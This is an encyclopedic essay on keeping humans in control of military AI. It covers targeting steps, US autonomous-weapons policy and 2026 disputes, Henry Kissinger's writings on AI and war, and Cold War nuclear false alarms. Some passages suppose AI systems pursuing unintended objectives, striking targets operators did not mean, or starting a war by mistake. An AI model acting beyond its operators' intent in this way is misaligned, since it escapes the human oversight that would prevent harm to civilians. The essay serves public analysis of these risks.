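# Human control of AI in war, and the warnings of Henry Kissinger and other statesmen

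## What it means to keep a human in the loop

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance images, propose targets, guide missiles and drones, and advise commanders. The debate over human control is about which of these tasks people must keep for themselves, and how much they must know and be able to do to have a meaningful part in a decision. The US Department of Defense issued the first national policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, and governments, soldiers, lawyers and campaigners have argued over the subject ever since. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and other former security leaders also addressed the subject, Kissinger in the last years of his life.

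The usual answer to concerns about AI in war is that a human must stay "in the loop". People use that phrase for arrangements that leave very different amounts to the machine, and the differences are hard to see without knowing what a strike involves.

### The steps of a strike

Targeting staffs treat an attack as a cycle. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, gives one standard version: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Counting the decision to attack as a separate step makes seven, and AI can be used in each.

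1. Detect. A drone, satellite, radar or microphone picks something up. Software can sift hours of video and flag the few seconds that contain a vehicle.
2. Identify. A classifier, meaning a program trained on labelled examples, can attach a name and a confidence score to the object: missile launcher, 0.94.
3. Track. Software can join sightings from several sensors into one moving dot and predict where it will go next.
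4. Choose a target. Staff weigh this object against others and against their orders. Software can rank the candidates, match a weapon to each and estimate the civilian harm.
5. Approve. A commander authorises the attack, often with a lawyer's advice. AI can write the recommendation, or the designers can remove the step.
6. Attack. Onboard software can steer a weapon and recognise its target after jamming has cut the radio link.
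7. Assess. Software can compare images from before and after, and its verdict helps decide whether to strike again.

People do more in a strike than approve it. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small piloted drone as work for three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike. A pilot who sees through the camera that a supposed launcher is a fuel lorry can turn away. If software takes over the flying and the watching, the commander still formally makes the decision, but fewer people can notice a mistake.

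The law of armed conflict places three basic duties on whoever plans or decides an attack:

- Distinction: aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage anticipated.
- Precaution: take all feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

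A classifier that correctly labels a launcher helps with the first duty but not the second, which depends on who is near the launcher and how much destroying it would matter that day.

### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves that particular action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no one can approve or stop individual actions once someone has activated the system. Even then, people have built the system, decided to use it and chosen where to use it.

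One machine can move between these arrangements within a minute. Zweibelson (2023), in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, gives the example of an air-defence system that fires at incoming rockets on its own but may wait for a human decision when something as large as an aircraft enters the airspace. He also writes of operators "falling off the loop" when a system is too fast for them to keep up. Such an operator still has a stop button. The labels describe who is able to intervene, not whether that person has the time or information to do it well.

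### Weapons, target lists and strategic advice

People tend to confuse three uses of AI in public argument. The first is the autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition is close to the wording of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It covers weapons with a human on the loop as well as out of it, because a person who can override the weapon has still not chosen its target.

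The same directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Many homing missiles qualify, although nobody steers them after launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) treats "semi-autonomous" and "human in the loop" as the same thing. The operator may select a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of three tanks, but not every tank of a given model. A drone sent to attack those three tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to attack any tank of that model is autonomous.

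The second use is the decision-support system, which gathers information, proposes targets or recommends actions, while a person formally decides. The third is advice to leaders on strategy. A minister might ask a language model whether a neighbour's mobilisation is a bluff, or how an enemy would respond to a blockade. The answer could affect whether there is a war, even though the exchange mentions no target or weapon.

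A rule written for autonomous weapons can miss target-list software and AI strategic advisers because it tests whether a machine selects and engages targets. Target-list software selects targets, in the everyday sense, but leaves the engaging to others, and a strategic adviser does neither. Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapon systems, but it covers a weapon whose own software cues and prioritises targets for the operator. If the same algorithm runs on a computer at headquarters instead, its status is arguable, because the directive relies on a separate dictionary for the meaning of "weapon system". In a June 2026 letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego explicitly distinguished decision support software from weapons, asking what would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons, by semi-autonomous weapons, and from "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled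 decision support systems" (Gallego, 2026).

### Two standards of control

Most of the diplomatic argument concerns the first of those uses, and two phrases dominate it. Many states and campaigners want "meaningful human control", while US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". These standards set different requirements for the person in charge.

| | Meaningful human control | Appropriate levels of human judgment |
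|---|---|---|
| What a person must know | Enough about the target, its surroundings and the weapon to judge this attack | How the weapon works and fails, and the conditions it is entering; not necessarily the particular target |
| What a person must decide | The individual attack | How, when, where and why to use the weapon, which may then pick targets itself |
| What a person must be able to stop | The attack | The weapon's functions, by a clear shutdown procedure; nobody has to watch each attack |

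The left-hand column follows the campaign group Article 36 (2016), which reads existing law as requiring human judgment and control over individual attacks. The group does not insist that a person approve each shot, because one attack can involve several. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) proposes rules for the conditions, such as a shape or a heat signature, under which a sensor-driven weapon applies force. That would leave room for some weapons that find their own targets within tight limits.

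How much human control is needed also depends on context. iPRAW, an international panel of researchers on autonomous weapons, compared a system that shoots down incoming shells with one that fires back at their source. The machine's function is the same in both cases. The panel thought that good design and continued supervision could be enough for the first system, but that the second requires a person to understand the situation at the target and make a legal judgment before firing.

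The right-hand column is official US policy, and it is intentionally permissive. The U.S. government's *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for UN talks, called the standard "a deliberate decision to permit" weapons programmed to make targeting decisions. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explained that a person must assess the environment and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously, and that the requirement for human judgment does not mean a human in the loop. The directive also requires that operators be trained in the weapon's limits, and that a weapon break off or request further input if it cannot finish its engagement within the intended time and area.

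The two camps disagree about what the law already demands. The U.S. government (2019) regards the existing law of armed conflict as a comprehensive framework for autonomy in weapons. At UN talks in 2025, Reaching Critical Will reported, US diplomats said that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term, not a legal requirement, and that states interpret such terms differently. Forty-two states called for meaningful human control in a joint statement that September. Britain and NATO use their own wording. The Cove calls the various national wordings "siblings" that rest on the same law but differ in the procedures, training and audits they imply. That seems right for a weapon under constant watch, but the standards differ greatly for a weapon sent out to search alone.

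### One launcher, four arrangements

Suppose intelligence reports suggest that an enemy has hidden a mobile missile launcher in a valley with farms and a road. From the air, the launcher looks much like a long lorry carrying pipes.

In the first arrangement, a drone's software flags a vehicle, and no strike happens unless an officer approves it. She studies the video, checks it against other reports, looks for farm workers and says yes. A missile then homes in by itself. The software selected what she saw, but she decided that the object was a launcher and that the attack was lawful and worth making.

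If she instead has a veto, the system identifies the vehicle, selects it and starts a thirty-second countdown, and it attacks unless she cancels. If she watches closely and agrees, her judgment may be as good as before. If she is looking at another screen, or the link drops and the weapon is designed to continue without it, the software has chosen the target and nobody has made a decision about this vehicle. The directive's term for such a system is an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon.

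In the third arrangement she limits the weapon only to this valley, the next two hours, and anything that matches the profile of a launcher, and then has no contact with it. She has decided that an attack on any matching object within those limits would be acceptable, but the weapon determines which object matches and when to strike. The U.S. government's *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists this use of autonomy, in which the weapon engages specific targets that the commander did not know of when activating it. She has to judge proportionality in advance for the whole valley, including for a family that drives in after ninety minutes. US policy can allow this if she has good grounds for the limits she set. Supporters of meaningful human control might accept it for an empty valley and a short window, but would object to it for a whole district for a week.

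In the last arrangement, a decision-support system has searched a month of data and ranked forty suspected launchers, and the vehicle in the valley is number seven. The officer approves the strike, and a crew fires an ordinary guided missile. Formally, this is the same as the first arrangement, a semi-autonomous weapon with a human in the loop, but the software has determined which vehicles she considers, in what order and on what evidence. How much she decides depends on whether she has the means and the time to examine that evidence.

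The article in The Cove describes a strike decision from the commander's point of view. At 2.47 in the morning, a coalition partner's model sends a recommendation with a confidence score of 0.94. Analysts the commander has never met have spent sixteen hours preparing the analysis behind it. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty of those seconds to give advice.

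### The argument over definitions in 2026

These distinctions became a political issue in the United States in early 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The glossary of Directive 3000.09 has no entry for "fully autonomous weapon", the phrase at the centre of the dispute.

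On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Department of Defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline fell in early September, and no reliable public account shows whether the department met it. The memorandum also requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A commander could meet that definition by correcting the system after a bad strike.

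Officials disagree about what the existing policy requires. *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from the news site NOTUS, quotes a Defense Department official as saying that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop". That may be a fair account of practice, but the directive contains no such rule. Before the directive was revised in 2023, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the phrase had never appeared in department policy. The confusion is old. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that advocacy groups had imagined a basement full of killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon believed that autonomous weapons were prohibited.

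Some critics want a wider definition. *Defining Autonomy*, the CSIS paper, notes that the directive's test concerns what a system does, whatever it is made of. Software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and orders drones to strike can meet that test as well as any drone. The paper would therefore count as an autonomous weapon any agent, in a munition or in command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It says the directive would then cover anything whose actions can lead to a kill, but the proposed wording is narrower than that. Software that ranks forty launchers and waits for an officer's approval still depends on human intervention, so the fourth arrangement would fall outside the definition.

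Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a smaller change and points to a different weakness. Some weapons can technically operate with full autonomy, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select and engage targets by itself, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended" to engage only what an operator has selected, so the same drone may fit both descriptions. An army could then take the human out of the loop by changing an instruction, without changing the hardware.

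Congress has tried to clarify the vaguer of the two standards. According to Liang, the defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. None of the features Liang lists requires anyone to approve a strike before it happens. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more for the Pentagon to decide.

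## What Kissinger argued about AI and war

Henry Kissinger (1923–2023) was national security adviser and secretary of state under presidents Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford. He became known in the 1950s as a scholar of nuclear strategy, and he negotiated the 1972 agreements that first limited US and Soviet strategic arms. He began studying AI in his nineties and continued until he died.

Kissinger argued that AI reaches conclusions people cannot retrace and acts faster than leaders can deliberate. He also argued that nobody can count AI capabilities as they can count missiles, so rivals cannot judge each other's strength, and deterrence and diplomacy depend on such judgments. He therefore concluded that people must keep the decisive choices in war and that rival powers must talk before a crisis, but not that armies should do without AI.

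### How the argument developed

By his own account, Kissinger nearly skipped a conference session on AI in the mid-2010s, but stayed to hear a speaker describe a program that had taught itself the board game Go and would soon challenge the world's best players. He went on to discuss AI with technologists and then wrote an essay for The Atlantic, *How the Enlightenment Ends* (Kissinger, 2018). In it, he worried that AI may misread its instructions, change how people think and what they value, and reach a goal without being able to explain how. The essay is the only one of his main texts on AI that he wrote alone, and it contains little about war.

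Kissinger's military argument about AI dates from 2019. That August he published *The Metamorphosis*, which has a section on AI and grand strategy, with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In November he spoke at a conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created and Schmidt chaired. According to Gizmodo's *Henry Kissinger Warns That AI Will Fundamentally Alter Human Consciousness*, he told the audience that AI was "bound to change the nature of strategy and warfare" and that governments would have to rethink arms control.

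The same three men wrote *The Age of AI* (2021). Newsweek printed part of its discussion of war that November as *Machines Don't Blink*. Kissinger returned to the subject at a forum in Washington National Cathedral in November 2022, in a CBS interview in May 2023, and in an October 2023 essay with Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist. He died on 29 November 2023. His last book, *Genesis*, written with Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, came out a year later.

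The joint texts do not show who wrote which sentence, but the interviews and transcripts identify each speaker, and some of the most vivid military examples are Schmidt's. In the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), Schmidt warns of a computer that starts a war by mistake. He also imagines a machine giving up an aircraft carrier and five thousand lives because its calculation favours the loss. Kissinger spoke more about whether leaders would understand what they were relying on, and about how rivals would deal with each other.

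### Conclusions that nobody can retrace

Kissinger's favourite illustration was AlphaZero, a program that was given only the rules of chess, learned the game in a few hours by playing against itself, and then won in a style that no human had used. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Schmidt described halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers found by using software to search chemical compounds. Kissinger broke in to say that the scientists knew the drug worked but did not know why.

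He drew two claims from such cases. The first is that a machine may pursue something other than what people asked for. He put this most boldly in the 2018 essay, which says that ordinary automation deals with means, but AI "deals with ends; it establishes its own objectives". The second is that leaders cannot check a machine's advice even when it is pursuing the right goal. In CBS News' *Henry Kissinger at 100* (2023), the example was a wartime recommendation that the president and his advisers think horrifyingly unwise. "We cannot double-check it," Kissinger said, because nobody can review everything the machine has learned.

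His own example counts against the first claim, because AlphaZero did not choose its goal. Its designers gave it the rules and the objective of winning, and it discovered new ways to win. Kissinger later put the point better in *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade*, a November 2021 interview with TIME. He described an operator who names target A and a weapon that finds something else that meets the criteria "even better". A program that has learned to recognise missile launchers as long vehicles under netting will also find lorries carrying pipes. The program has no goal of its own, but a slightly wrong description of the right goal is enough for it to kill the wrong people.

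The usual answer to the second claim is that leaders have always relied on judgments they could not retrace, such as an experienced officer's hunch or an agent's report from a foreign capital. On this view, leaders need a record of reliability, which testing can supply even if nobody understands the mechanism. Halicin supports this answer, since researchers can test a drug on bacteria. Kissinger accepted part of it. In 2019 he said that planners would have to test themselves in war games, and even in real operations, to find out how far they could trust the algorithms.

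But nobody can do a trial run of a war between great powers. Kissinger told TIME that nobody had tested AI weapons in a large operation, so nobody could predict what would happen when AI fighter planes from both sides met. The opacity of AI therefore matters most for rare decisions that cannot be repeated. It is a stronger objection to software that advises a president on whether an enemy is bluffing than to software that detects incoming rockets, which engineers can test thousands of times. Language models have changed the problem a little since 2018, because they can write out reasons for whatever they recommend. Those reasons need not be the ones that produced the recommendation, so a leader may have a fluent explanation and still be unable to check the advice.

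### Faster than leaders can think

Kissinger stated the second premise most clearly in the TIME interview. An attack may come faster than a human brain can analyse it, and he called the result a vicious circle. A government has an incentive to automate its response, but does not want it "so automatic that it can act on a judgment you might not make". Once one side automates, its rival also has less time and the same incentive to automate. In the same conversation, Schmidt proposed to remedy this with mutual limits on how fast such systems run.

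This premise is open to several objections. Missiles have to be intercepted at machine speed, but leaders can take longer to decide whether to go to war. The nuclear powers faced similar time pressure when missiles cut the flight time between continents to about 30 minutes, and they responded in part by making quick decisions unnecessary. Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, recall how strategists spread nuclear weapons among submarines, bombers and land-based missiles so that enough would survive a first strike to retaliate. A leader who knows that the submarines will survive does not have to respond immediately. Automatic fire is not new either. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), an article in the Texas National Security Review, points out that many drones and other weapons already have fully automated engagement modes.

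The reply is that many other targets cannot hide as submarines can. In *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, a sympathetic essay on the 2021 book, Gardels lists power grids, air traffic control, fleets and nuclear command networks, all of which become easier to disrupt as they become more digital. An attack on these could quickly deprive leaders of the information they need to wait calmly. So the premise holds for some parts of a conflict, especially cyberattack and air defence, but much less for the decision to start one. How often fast systems escalate a conflict is an empirical question, and Kissinger offered analogies rather than data to answer it.

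### Capabilities that nobody can count

Kissinger told the Council on Foreign Relations that nuclear technology was much more transparent than AI because it "was large and could be counted". Two years later, he and Allison expanded on the contrast, arguing that nuclear weapons needed enrichment plants and other heavy industry, and that the products were physical objects. Limits became possible where each side could verify what the other was doing. They argued that AI evolves in people's minds and in laboratories, and that outsiders can hardly observe its deployment. They added that private companies lead its development and that it spreads too fast for traditional arms control, which took decades.

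The uncertainty extends to a country's own forces. *The Age of AI*, as quoted by Gizmodo, warns that even the powers that own an AI weapon "may not know exactly how powerful it is". In an interview for a 2021 Financial Times column, *US and China must heed Kissinger's stark warnings*, Kissinger said that neither Washington nor Beijing knew enough to say whether China was ahead, or what it could do with a lead.

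His essay with Allison also provides grounds for an objection. Kissinger and Allison say that only the United States and China had the "mass computing capacity" to train the most advanced models, and they want a national commission to propose continuous assessment of that capacity. Computing power comes from chips housed in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity. A rival can estimate these physical assets, though less exactly than it can count missile silos.

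In *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an excerpt of *Genesis* in Foreign Affairs, Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie (2024) write that a larger model is not superior in every setting, that many small systems may neutralise a big one, and that a sudden breakthrough could reverse everyone's position. Governments may also hide their progress or publish misleading research. A rival that counted a country's chips would therefore know roughly how much AI the country can train and run, but much less about what that AI can do in a battle.

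Kissinger probably made the nuclear past look clearer than it was. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that turned out not to exist. The two sides signed their first limits on strategic arms only in 1972, when satellites could photograph launchers. For much of the period he described as transparent, the superpowers were guessing about each other's forces. This weakens his contrast between nuclear weapons and AI, but it also suggests that rivals could be guessing about each other's AI for a long time, since satellites cannot photograph it.

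### What deterrence needs rivals to know

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. According to *The Metamorphosis*, deterrence in the nuclear age assumed that the parties were rational and that an enemy could neutralise the other side's forces only through deliberate acts that would destroy the enemy as well. Kissinger told the Financial Times that nuclear strategists could at least conceive of "some symmetry between the damage on each side". He saw a very great danger of escalation if an unrestrained arms race moved on from nuclear weapons to AI.

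He also thought bargaining would suffer. In his 2019 remarks he said that a government can hardly "put on the table" a capability that is secret and always changing, and that the victim of an attack might not know for a while who was responsible. He doubted that a government could reassure its rival even if it wanted to. *The Age of AI* extends the point to combat, arguing that traditional strategy assumes a human opponent whose conduct fits a recognisable pattern, whereas an AI that pilots an aircraft follows a logic that may be "unsusceptible to traditional signals and feints".

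Deterrence requires less knowledge than much of this implies. A government needs to know that an attack would bring unbearable retaliation, not whether it is somewhat stronger or weaker than its rival. Kissinger said nearly this in The Economist's *A conversation with Henry Kissinger* (2023), remarking that "stronger" is not an accurate word in the nuclear field because destruction reaches a huge level so quickly. Rivals can therefore know little about each other's AI and still deter each other, as long as neither side's AI can find the other's submarines or cut off its commanders. This ignorance might even make a cautious government more cautious.

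Deterrence depends on that last condition, which a government cannot confirm. A state that suspects its rival has found its submarines has a reason to act early, even if it is wrong. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, writes that new technologies, including AI, "may threaten or enhance" stability, depending on how fast they spread and how they affect deterrence, defence and decisions in a crisis. This position is safer than Kissinger's, because his argument shows how AI could undermine deterrence but not that it will.

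He cited 1914 more than any other historical case. In 2019 he compared AI to the series of logical steps that led to the First World War. He described to TIME mobilisation plans so finely geared that nobody could stop them without putting their own side at a disadvantage, and he stressed to the Financial Times how little Britain and Germany knew of each other's aims. None of this involved AI, but the mobilisation plans are a good analogy for what he feared because they worked rather like an automatic system. People designed them and then could not interrupt them when they most needed to.

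### What he said about human control

Kissinger's statements on this are firm about the principle and loose about the mechanism.

In 2019, Kissinger said he expected algorithms to become a standard part of decision-making, and that decision makers "have to think through the limits of it" (quoted in The Sociable's *'Google is a threat to civilization'*). *The Age of AI* develops the argument most fully. As quoted by Gardels, it calls for automating defences "without ceding the essential element of human control", and for preventing AI that outpaces human decision makers from taking irretrievable actions with strategic consequences. In a crisis, it says, "human beings must bear final responsibility for whether advanced weapons are deployed". It also calls for adversaries to agree on ways of gaining time, so that people can make irrevocable decisions at a human pace.

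Speaking for himself at the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2021, Kissinger said that "we should not abdicate the basic decision to artificial intelligence". He added that he would be very uneasy if interacting AI systems settled ultimate ethical questions without an essential human role. At the cathedral in 2022 he contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which are destructive but cannot start themselves "on the basis of their perception" of danger or pick their own targets. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*, Ignatius also records him asking how anyone could build restraints into machines when some fighter planes could already fight without human intervention.

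None of these statements requires a person to approve each strike. A commander could keep "final responsibility for whether advanced weapons are deployed" while releasing an autonomous weapon to find its own targets. For ordinary battlefield weapons, the book's wording is therefore closer to the US standard of appropriate human judgment than to the meaningful human control that campaigners seek. Its demands are stricter for actions that could start or widen a war between major powers. These plainly include nuclear use, although the sentences refer to "irrevocable" decisions and "advanced weapons" and do not state a rule for nuclear launch.

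He also expressed less confidence than the book does that human control would last. When Ted Koppel suggested in a CBS interview that the American promise to keep AI under human control was impossible in practice, Kissinger did not dispute it. He called control "a highly desirable objective" but said that the speed of AI "will make it problematical in crisis situations".

Kissinger did not want to stop the technology either. He told the Bush Center's *Henry Kissinger on Artificial Intelligence, Authoritarianism, and Hope* (2019) that AI was "out of the box" and that nobody had the opportunity to abolish it. "The US needs to maintain a high level of performance in AI," he said, according to the South China Morning Post's *Kissinger warns China and US to guard against all-out artificial intelligence conflict*. *The Age of AI* argues that if the United States and its allies halted their progress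 on AI weapons, the world would be less balanced and no more peaceful, and the most formidable capabilities would develop with less regard for democratic accountability.

He and Allison dismissed calls for a pause or a ban on AI development, arguing that no great power has ever given up a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. Kissinger put his hopes in talks between Washington and Beijing and, later, an international agency. These positions are consistent but in strong tension, because the fear of falling behind, which he accepted as a reason to build military AI, also pushes governments to automate their responses.

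### Whether *Genesis* changed his view

The Foreign Affairs excerpt begins more hopefully. It says that AI is "immune to fear and favor" and so introduces "a new possibility of objectivity in strategic decision-making". It suggests that AI might find ways to reconcile competing human interests, and even that people may accept a machine as an impartial third party in security matters, as a couple in a bitter divorce accepts a mediator.

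Some of the arguments in *Genesis* (2024) depart from what Kissinger had said before. In 2021 he told TIME that AI weapons would bring "slight uncertainty" about what they would attack. *Genesis* predicts machines that kill with "little degree of uncertainty" and shrink the gap between what a commander intends and what happens. In December 2021 he said his deepest concern was the temptation to let AI do the final conceptual thinking, while *Genesis* allows that AI might do that thinking well.

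*Genesis* still concludes that people should stay in control, but for a different reason. Immediately after the sentence on objectivity, it calls for preserving "human subjectivity, which is essential for the responsible exercise of force". The earlier texts argue that people must decide because the machine may be wrong in ways they cannot detect. *Genesis* argues that people should decide even if the machine is right, because somebody has to be responsible. Unlike the earlier reason, this one does not weaken as systems become more reliable.

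The claim that AI would be objective is the weakest part of the argument. A system without fear can still be wrong, and it still works from data and goals that people selected. Kissinger and his co-authors also present immunity to fear first as an advantage and then, a few pages later, as a danger, and they do not reconcile the two. They write that awareness of one's own weakness has often produced restraint in war, and they wonder what would restrain an AI that feels no pain. They compare such an AI to a chess program that has no instruction for when the game ends and plays on to the last pawn.

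It is unclear how much of the new tone is Kissinger's. According to EDRM's *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, Schmidt has said that Kissinger led the writing and finished the last chapter in the week before he died. That is good evidence that he endorsed the book, but not that he wrote any particular sentence. The new tone also fits his earlier record, since he said in 2019 that AI might even "save us". *Genesis* looks like a change of emphasis, as Kissinger had always expected both great benefits and great dangers from AI.

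### What reviewers made of the books

Reviewers in the security field mostly praised *The Age of AI*. The political scientist Joseph Nye called it fascinating (Nye, 2021). Glenn (2023), reviewing it for the US Army War College, found it an effective primer whose implications for national security deserved attention, but thought that readers well versed in AI would learn little. Glenn's assessment is fair, since the book has no technical findings of its own. Its contribution is to connect known properties of machine learning with what Cold War strategists believed about stability.

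Gizmodo's reviewer was harsher and saw American exceptionalism and an old Cold Warrior's habits. This criticism is strongest against the passage on democratic accountability. A Chinese strategist could write the same passage with the countries swapped, and each government would then have an argument for building more.

Another criticism concerns the comparison with nuclear weapons, which Kissinger relied on throughout. Paul Scharre, a former US official who has written two books on AI and warfare, discusses it in a Carnegie Council interview that includes cautions about applying ideas such as deterrence and the arms race to AI. Kissinger and Allison similarly conceded that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter at least as much as the similarities, but they still took most of their lessons from the nuclear case.

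### The objection from his own record

Critics have also cited Kissinger's career against him. Gizmodo's *Henry Kissinger, the Man Who Nearly Started WWIII, Is Making Bonkers Predictions* makes the charge in its headline, and two nuclear alerts support it.

In October 1969 Nixon and Kissinger secretly ordered US nuclear forces to a higher state of readiness. They wanted Soviet leaders to notice and to fear that Nixon might act recklessly over Vietnam unless Moscow pressed North Vietnam to make concessions. The operation lasted more than two weeks, and towards its end bombers carrying nuclear weapons patrolled the far north. Most of the commanders involved did not know the operation's purpose. Soviet leaders did not secure the concessions from North Vietnam.

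The second alert came on the night of 24 October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had written that his country might act alone to enforce a ceasefire. Kissinger led a late meeting at the White House without Nixon, and within hours the officials there had put US forces around the world, including nuclear forces, on a higher alert. The Soviet government did not respond with a nuclear alert, and the crisis eased the next day.

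In 2023 Kissinger defended such methods in general terms to The Economist. He said that in a crisis "imposed on us", the Nixon administration would escalate very rapidly so as not to "slide by little steps into unanticipated catastrophe", but added that he did not recommend the principle. The defence fits 1973 better than 1969, when nobody had imposed a crisis and he and Nixon were trying to frighten an adversary into helping them.

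The Financial Times column says readers should separate Kissinger's analysis from moral judgments of his record, and a man can be right about a danger he once helped to create. But the alerts of 1969 and 1973 are relevant to the analysis too. People had complete control of both decisions and used it to raise the risk of nuclear war, so a rule that people must bear final responsibility would have changed nothing. In 1969 the people carrying out the orders could not have explained them, so military decisions can be opaque even without AI. In 1973 a handful of officials decided within hours, late at night and without the president.

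Even so, other people still had room to stop. Soviet leaders could look at the American alert in 1973, ask what it was for, and choose not to match it. An automatic system with a fixed threshold might have matched it at once. This is a more modest argument for human control than one that relies on the wisdom of statesmen. A slow process with people on both sides gives somebody a chance to refuse the next step, but it offers no protection when neither side wants to refuse.

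Kissinger told The Economist that rapid escalation had worked "because we were stronger than Russia," although he immediately qualified the word "stronger." A government that escalates quickly expects its rival to recognize that it is the weaker side and back down. If Kissinger was right that nobody can measure a rival's AI, two governments could each believe they were the stronger side and escalate, expecting the other to back down.

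## Nuclear warning and the decision to launch

Kissinger relied mostly on analogy when he warned about fast machines and hurried leaders, but there are records of false nuclear warnings. American and Soviet computers several times showed missile attacks that were not happening. Declassified memoranda and later interviews describe what the officers on duty saw and why they held back.

### The minutes available

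An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast may take only 10 to 15. The table gives rough times for a Russian attack with land-based missiles. Neither government publishes a schedule, so the figures rely on outside estimates, many of them by Bruce Blair, a researcher and former US missile launch officer.

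| Minutes after the attack begins | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the missiles' exhaust |
| 1 to 4 | Duty officers judge whether the signal is real |
| 4 to 8 | Officers set up a conference call, reach the president and describe the options |
| 8 to 15 | The president decides; ground radars may by now be tracking the missiles |
| 15 to 20 | The order reaches the crews, and US missiles leave their silos |
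| 25 to 30 | The first warheads land |

Silos cannot move, so an attacker can target them, and a president who waits may lose the missiles inside. "Launch on warning" means firing those missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before any warhead lands. The United States keeps this option but has not committed to using it. A president could also wait and retaliate hours later with missiles from submarines at sea.

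The president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons, and no US law requires anyone else's agreement. Officers assess the warning, advisers give advice and crews check that the order is authentic. At the time of the 1979 and 1980 alarms, there were three levels of conference call for escalating a warning from a display to the president: a missile display conference among duty officers, a threat assessment conference, and a missile attack conference that included the president and the defence secretary.

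### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a mass Soviet attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Someone had mistakenly fed a test scenario into the live warning system, and the computers passed it automatically to other command centres. Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the error to President Jimmy Carter in a memorandum, which is preserved with its covering notes as Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

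The NORAD staff could not tell at first that the alarm was false. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the display showed the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. But officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, also received some sensor data directly, and within a minute they had noticed discrepancies. The satellites had detected no launches, the radars had detected no submarine missiles, and both were working normally. A threat assessment conference dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes, and nobody convened the conference that would have included the president.

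By then fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces went on alert. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Brown wrote within two weeks and had access to the commanders involved, so his account probably deserves more weight on this point, though he was also defending a system he was responsible for.

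The three alarms of 1980 had a different cause. On 28 May, Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, while a reserve command centre's display showed 9,000. Brown described the next alarm to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles and then 200, and in under two minutes the command had ordered its crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. After six minutes the display showed 2,020. The Pentagon's display showed nothing for twelve minutes, then 200 missiles, then 220 that had supposedly already landed. NORAD reported that its satellites and radars had detected nothing, and the alert ended after 33 minutes. Engineers changed the software to catch the fault, but on 6 June it happened again, and the crews started their engines again.

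Brown traced all three alarms to a minicomputer at NORAD that prepared data for transmission. It should have sent a string of zeroes when there were no missiles to report, but it had begun to insert random 2s. NORAD's own display received its data by another route and never showed a false missile. The displays at the other centres showed both the missile counts and whether any sensor had detected something. No sensor had, so the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start.

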